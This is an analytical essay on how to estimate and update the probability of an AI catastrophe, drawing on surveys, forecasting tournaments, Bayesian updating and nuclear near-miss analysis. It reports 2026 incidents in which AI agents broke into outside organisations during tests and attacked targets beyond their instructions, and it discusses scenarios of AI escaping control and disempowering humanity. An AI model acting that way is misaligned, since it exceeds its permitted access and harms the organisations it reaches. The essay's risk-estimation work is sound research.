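The best evidence of a change in opinion comes from asking similar people the same question twice. In 2022 and 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The median answer was the same in both years but varied with the wording of the question. It was 5% when the question was whether advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 10% when the question specified that humans would be unable to control the AI, even though that condition should make the event less likely.

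In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. In a 2023 project, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

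The institute chose the group that gave the 20% estimate because its members were worried, and it asked them about a broader event than extinction. Putting that figure on a graph next to the experts' 3% would therefore give the false impression of a sevenfold rise in a year. The time limit mattered too. Over the next thousand years, and with a broader definition of disaster, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

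Public statements of p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, are even less comparable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists figures of 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, around 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, and many give no date. Amodei first gave his range in 2023 and said 25% in 2025, which may be a small increase or the top of the same range. Hinton calls such numbers a wild guess. Reporters seek out people with striking views, so the average of published figures can rise without anyone changing their mind.

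### Nearer questions

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to learn much from it. One remedy is to find a question that will be answered soon and whose answer would change the long-run estimate. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and resist shutdown before 2030. She puts the risk of extinction at 10% if this happens and 2% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. In 2030 it should move to 10% or 2%. A question is useless for this purpose if her estimate would stay at 3.6% whatever the answer.

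To test a method for finding useful questions, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their view of extinction risk. The average new question due to be answered by 2030 was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. This is promising, but it rests on eight people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which may be wrong. When the institute posted some of the questions on Metaculus, they attracted little attention.

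In the project with worried and sceptical participants, one of the best questions was whether evaluators would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants expected the answer to close only a small part of the gap between the two groups.

Near-term results have also not shown whose long-run forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But when the institute compared participants across all the questions resolved by then, it found no clear relation between their accuracy and how worried they were about extinction.

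### Scoring forecasters against each other

The other remedy is to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021. Each forecaster tries to predict the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If she expects the other group to think hard and make the same kind of prediction, her best strategy is to look for the answer that good evidence would lead both groups to.

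They tested this on questions with known outcomes, where forecasters rewarded in this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right. They also asked two separate teams to estimate how many lives Covid-19 policies would save, and the teams gave similar answers. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, because the teams may have made the same mistakes.

The same weakness is more serious for AI catastrophe. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other group to say 1% scores higher by answering 1%. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, and after months of discussion the experts and the superforecasters still disagreed by a factor of about eight on extinction from AI. The method gave them a reason to consider each other's views carefully, but no outcome could show which group was closer.

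Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would use a related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, to set prices. The government would insure AI developers against catastrophe and charge each a fee based on a survey of experts, including the developers themselves. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. An answer earns a higher score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

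score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

If 30% of experts say that the hazard is above 1% a year, but the group predicted that only 20% would, that answer scores ln(1.5), or 0.41. The opposite answer, given by 70% when the group predicted 80%, scores −0.13. The idea is that people who hold an unpopular opinion usually expect it to be more common than others do, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than the group predicted.

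In a 2012 study of about 2,000 psychologists, this scoring method made participants more willing to admit to questionable research practices, which suggests it can encourage honesty. Trout's scheme is still a proposal, and developers would have an obvious reason to collude on low answers. Even if everyone answered honestly, the fee would reflect only experts' beliefs about the hazard.

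## Updating an AI catastrophe estimate as signals arrive

Suppose a group of experts put the hazard of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year in January, and in July some AI agents break into a company's computers. One way to decide how far to move the January figure is to apply Bayes' rule in steps: choose an event and a starting hazard, let the hazard drift between dates, weigh each signal by how much more likely it is in a dangerous world than in a safe one, and report a range.

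The worked example below uses invented numbers to estimate the probability of an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody appears to have published a series of AI catastrophe estimates updated in this way as signals arrive, although surveys and forecasting platforms record changes in opinion.

### Choosing a starting hazard

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the new one. The frequency of catastrophe among them gives a starting estimate. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects such classes for human extinction caused by superhuman AI. Estimates from these classes range from a 1 in 10,000 to a 1 in 6 chance by 2070.

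Even a single reference class can give very different estimates. One class is animals that had to live alongside a more intelligent newcomer. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so he also divides the half by eight, which gives 6.3%. Dividing by the 450 species of primate instead gives 0.1%.

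Another class consists of past inventions that looked threatening. None of them caused extinction, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. With his Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the estimate after n inventions without an extinction is 0.5/(n + 1), which is 6.3% for seven inventions and 0.6% for 81. His estimates cover almost exactly this range because he counts inventions both individually and in broad categories.

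He then averages all the classes. Over fifty years, the ordinary weighted average is 3.75%, or about 0.08% a year. The geometric average, which is much more sensitive to very low estimates, is 0.03%, or about 0.0006% a year. The choice of average changes the starting hazard by a factor of more than 100.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can pick the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which one a person must rely on to get a high or low number. That is a fair defence of reference classes as a starting point, but they are much less useful for updating. One more harmless invention would lower the 6.3% to 5.6%, but a break-in by AI agents would not change an estimate based on what happened to the mammoths. He does include a class that extrapolates from the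 frequency of AI incidents so far to one that kills eight billion people, but he calls the fit poor. He recommends adjusting the starting figure by the odds that further arguments imply, and the same method works for a signal.

### Weighing a signal

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds:

odds after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely a signal is if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. If a signal is three times as likely in a year that ends in catastrophe as in one that doesn't, the odds become 3 to 99, or about 2.9%. A second, independent signal of the same strength makes the odds 9 to 99, or about 8.3%.

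If the second signal just repeats the first, as when two newspapers report the same break-in, the estimate stays at 2.9%. Most pairs of signals overlap only partly. Suppose that, once we know the first signal, the second is only 1.5 times as likely if there is danger as if there isn't. The estimate then rises to 4.3%.

Overlap between signals is a serious problem when estimating AI risk, because one new model can move share prices, dominate the news and lead forecasters to revise their dates, all in the same week. Treating these as three independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would raise a 1% estimate of catastrophe to 21% because of a single product release.

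The absence of a signal is also evidence. If a signal appears in 30% of years that end in catastrophe and 10% of other years, its absence lowers the estimate from 1% to 0.78%. Somebody who updates only when a signal appears will overestimate the risk.

There are no past AI catastrophes to study, so forecasters have to estimate the likelihood ratio by judgement. Some signals should probably have a ratio close to one. For example, Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell around AI releases, but the fall has several possible explanations unrelated to catastrophe.

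The calculation so far also overstates how informative signals usually are. A break-in may show that the world is dangerous, but even in a dangerous world, most years pass without a catastrophe. Suppose the hazard is 4% a year in a dangerous world and 0.25% in a safe one, and there is a 20% chance that ours is dangerous. The average hazard is again 1%. A signal three times likelier in the dangerous world raises the odds that ours is dangerous from 1:4 to 3:4, or a 43% probability. The hazard then rises to 1.9%, instead of the 2.9% given by the earlier calculation. More signals could raise it further, but not above the dangerous world's 4%.

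| | Chance that the world is dangerous | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 1.0% |
| First signal | 43% | 1.9% |
| A year passes without a catastrophe | 36% | 1.6% |
| Second, independent signal | 63% | 2.6% |

### Drift and quiet years

The third row of the table includes drift, with assumed chances of 20% that a dangerous world becomes safe during the year and 5% that a safe one becomes dangerous. Drift accounts for most of the fall from 43% to 36%, and surviving the year accounts for only about one percentage point.

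With AI, the drift might go the other way, because systems may become more capable faster than people learn to control them. If we swap the two chances, then even without any new signal, the probability of a dangerous world rises to 51% over the same year and the hazard rises to 2.2%. Anyone who publishes an estimate should therefore publish the drift rule with it.

Years without a catastrophe provide little information about the hazard, even if it never changes. Suppose someone starts with an average estimate of 2% a year and holds it about as firmly as if they had seen one catastrophe in 50 years. After five more years without one, it is as if they had seen one in 55 years, so the estimate falls to 1.8%. The 3/n bound also tightens very slowly.

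A catastrophe changes the estimate much more than a quiet year does. If one happens in the sixth year, the estimate rises to 2 in 56, or 1 in 28, and it takes another 44 quiet years to return to 1 in 50.

Julian Kozlowski, Laura Veldkamp and Venky Venkateswaran built a model of the American economy around this asymmetry in *The Tail That Wags the Economy* (2020). The people in their model don't know how likely large losses are, so they keep re-estimating the odds from all the data they have. The 2008 financial crisis added losses to that data, and those losses remained in it after the crisis ended. People therefore still thought another crisis was more likely than they had before 2008, and they invested less, which helps explain why output stayed below its earlier trend.

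People who learned about AI in this way would give almost no weight to an AI disaster until the first one happened, and would then worry about the next for decades, even if governments had fixed the cause. If they allowed for the hazard changing over time, they would worry for less time, because a disaster twenty years ago would be poor evidence about the hazard today. But they would still neglect the risk before the first disaster unless they also learned from events that stop short of disaster.

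### Near-misses at nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used such evidence since 1979. Its staff look for precursors, events that could have severely damaged a reactor's core if other things had also gone wrong. They calculate the chance that each event would have done so, and generally count it as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply. The reactor shut down automatically, and its emergency generators and pumps started. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) puts the chance of core damage at 4 in a million. Invented numbers can show how such a figure arises. Suppose the generators fail one time in 100, the pumps then fail one time in 50, and the operators then fail to restore cooling one time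 in 50. Multiplying the three gives 4 in a million. If one flood could disable both the generators and the pumps, the true chance would be higher.

Adding up these chances over all precursors gives an estimate of the hazard:

core-damage hazard per reactor-year = number of precursors × average chance of escalation / reactor-years of operation

For the first study, which covered 1969 to 1979, analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports, found 169 precursors and estimated a hazard of 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). For 1980 and 1981 they found 58 precursors, more per calendar year than before, but estimated a hazard of 1.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year, about a fourteenth of the earlier figure. The typical precursor had become less likely to escalate, partly because plants had more reliable equipment and extra protection after the 1979 accident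 at Three Mile Island. A near-miss can therefore be evidence that the hazard was higher than people thought, and can also lead to a lower hazard if people fix what went wrong.

The number of precursors alone is a poor measure of risk. Hunter counts 74 between 2015 and 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk.

Estimates of the chance that an incident will escalate also depend on which failures analysts can imagine. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the symptoms and cut the flow of cooling water. Valves of this type had stuck open before. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), few if any reactor engineers would have believed beforehand that operators could make those mistakes. Engineers would therefore have given the earlier incidents a far lower chance of escalating than we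 would now.

These methods are difficult to test because the true accident rate of a real industry is unknown. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, used simulations to compare several ways of estimating accident rates from precursors. Even a method that does well in simulations needs good estimates of the chance that a precursor escalates into an accident.

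### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back as far as April. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, has added evidence from 122 test runs. Some of this might count as a precursor to a mass-casualty disaster, though none of it was one.

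The nuclear method multiplies the number of incidents per year by the chance that each one escalates into the chosen disaster. The table assumes that laboratories disclose five serious incidents a year.

| Chance that an incident escalates | Annual hazard if laboratories disclose every incident | Annual hazard if they disclose one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
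| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% |

The highest figure is 1,000 times the lowest, and the incidents do little to narrow the range. Seeing none of five incidents escalate would rule out only an escalation chance above about 45%. Nuclear engineers can test generators to estimate how often they fail, but nobody has comparable data on how often an AI agent that breaks into one company would go on to damage a power grid, or how often people would stop it in time.

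The second unknown is how many of their incidents AI laboratories disclose. American nuclear plants must report safety failures by law, and Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute" because resident inspectors would notice an omission and the penalties are severe. AI laboratories have no resident government inspectors. A speaker at the workshop behind the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) pointed out that many near-misses go unreported even in industries with formal reporting systems. The right-hand column probably exaggerates the effect, though, because undisclosed incidents may be milder than disclosed ones.

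A change in disclosure can also look like a change in danger. Suppose a dangerous world averages five disclosed incidents a year and a safe world averages two. If incidents happen independently, a year with five is 4.9 times likelier in the dangerous world. But if laboratories have started to search their records more carefully, so that even a safe world would now average five disclosed incidents, a year with five is not evidence of danger. Similarly, Sattison warns against reading overall trends into the nuclear reports because the rules for selecting and analysing events kept changing.

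Incident counts also depend on how many AI systems are in use. If incidents rise from two to six a year while the number of agents grows tenfold, each agent is less likely to cause an incident. The total hazard has still tripled if each incident is as likely as before to escalate into a catastrophe. A developer might care more about the rate per agent, but the probability of catastrophe depends on the total.

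Analysts must also decide what counts as one incident. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they were in the same test and exchanged messages, so it makes more sense to count one precursor than hundreds. AISI's test runs need different treatment because the testers choose both the situation and the number of runs. These runs can help to estimate one step of an escalation, such as how often a model attacks a target outside its instructions, but not how often the situation arises in ordinary use. Even if a behaviour never appeared in 122 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 2.5%.

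### Distributions instead of single numbers

The uncertainty about each step of an escalation can be very large. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, tries to represent it for a much worse event, in which an AI system escapes control and permanently disempowers humanity. The essay asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps, assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence. Their average answers were:

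| Step | Average probability |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gets the chance to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It gains enough power to disempower humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

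Multiplying these averages gives 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six answers. One low answer makes the product low, however high the others are. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%, which the essay presents as the best estimate.

The chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average of the possible risks, not their geometric mean. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, catastrophe happens about 10% of the time, but the geometric mean is only 1.4%. When the answers to different steps are independent, as in these simulations, the ordinary average of the results equals the product of the average answers, apart from sampling error. The simulations therefore give no reason to replace 18.7% with 1.6%. They do show how widely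 opinions differ and which steps matter most.

The steps are probably not independent either, and Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when they aren't. Somebody who thinks safe AI is hard to build may also think that a dangerous AI is hard to stop. Suppose two steps each have a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal chances. Both steps happen 25% of the time on average if the two probabilities vary independently, but 41% of the time if they are always high or low together. When the survey asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%, higher than the 18.7% from multiplying the steps, as expected if people's answers for the steps are correlated.

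Unlike a reference class, this model lets a forecaster use evidence about a particular step. If new tests lowered the average for the fifth step from 57% to 30%, the overall figure would fall from 18.7% to about 9.8%. But the survey set no deadline for the catastrophe, so the result is a total risk, which a forecaster would have to spread over future years to get a hazard rate.

*Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?* (Herzog, 2024) is even harder to compare with the others. Herzog's Bayesian simulation puts the probability of "normal" AI risks, which exclude existential risks, at 0.002–0.006% over a century. Yet this is far lower than most of the extinction estimates above, so he is evidently measuring something different.

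### Writing scenarios and pricing them

All these methods can miss a disaster that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose looking for such disasters systematically. One group writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its yearly probability and losses while tracking real events. The organisers combine the estimates, publish them and start again with a new scenario.

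The idea comes from an American terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from imagined attacks. One scenario is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, with the street corner, time and wind direction specified. This detail gives underwriters something definite to assess. Having other people write the scenarios also leaves underwriters free to give a frightening one a very low probability.

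Carpenter and colleagues calculate how much an analyst misses by relying only on observed events. Suppose the underwriters give a scenario a 0.1% annual chance and a loss of $100 billion, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. An analyst with only a 20% chance of noticing this risk would miss $80 million of that on average. But the calculation assumes the underwriters are right on average. If they greatly overestimate the risk, an analyst who ignores it could be closer to the truth.

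This process can take in the most new evidence, because every round includes real events. A near-miss could change the probability of one step in a scenario, much as a failed generator does in a nuclear analysis. But the published total can also rise when nothing in the world has changed. If the first ten scenarios each have a 0.1% annual chance and describe separate disasters, they add up to about 1% a year. Writing ten more like them would raise the total to about 2%. A series meant to show changes in the hazard would have to re-estimate the old scenarios in each round and report the effect of new ones separately.

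### Reporting a range

Suppose the starting hazard in the simple odds calculation is between 0.1% and 3%, with a central estimate of 1%, and the combined likelihood ratio of all the signals is between one and six, with a central estimate of three. The updated estimate is then 2.9%, with a range from 0.1% to 16%.

The range is wide because both the starting hazard and the ratio are uncertain. Fixing the ratio at three leaves a range of 0.3% to 8.5%, while fixing the starting hazard at 1% leaves a range of 1% to 5.7%. Two people who start at 0.1% and 3% will still disagree about the size of the danger after the update. But if they both accept a ratio of three, both should triple their odds, so they can agree on how much the signals have changed the danger.
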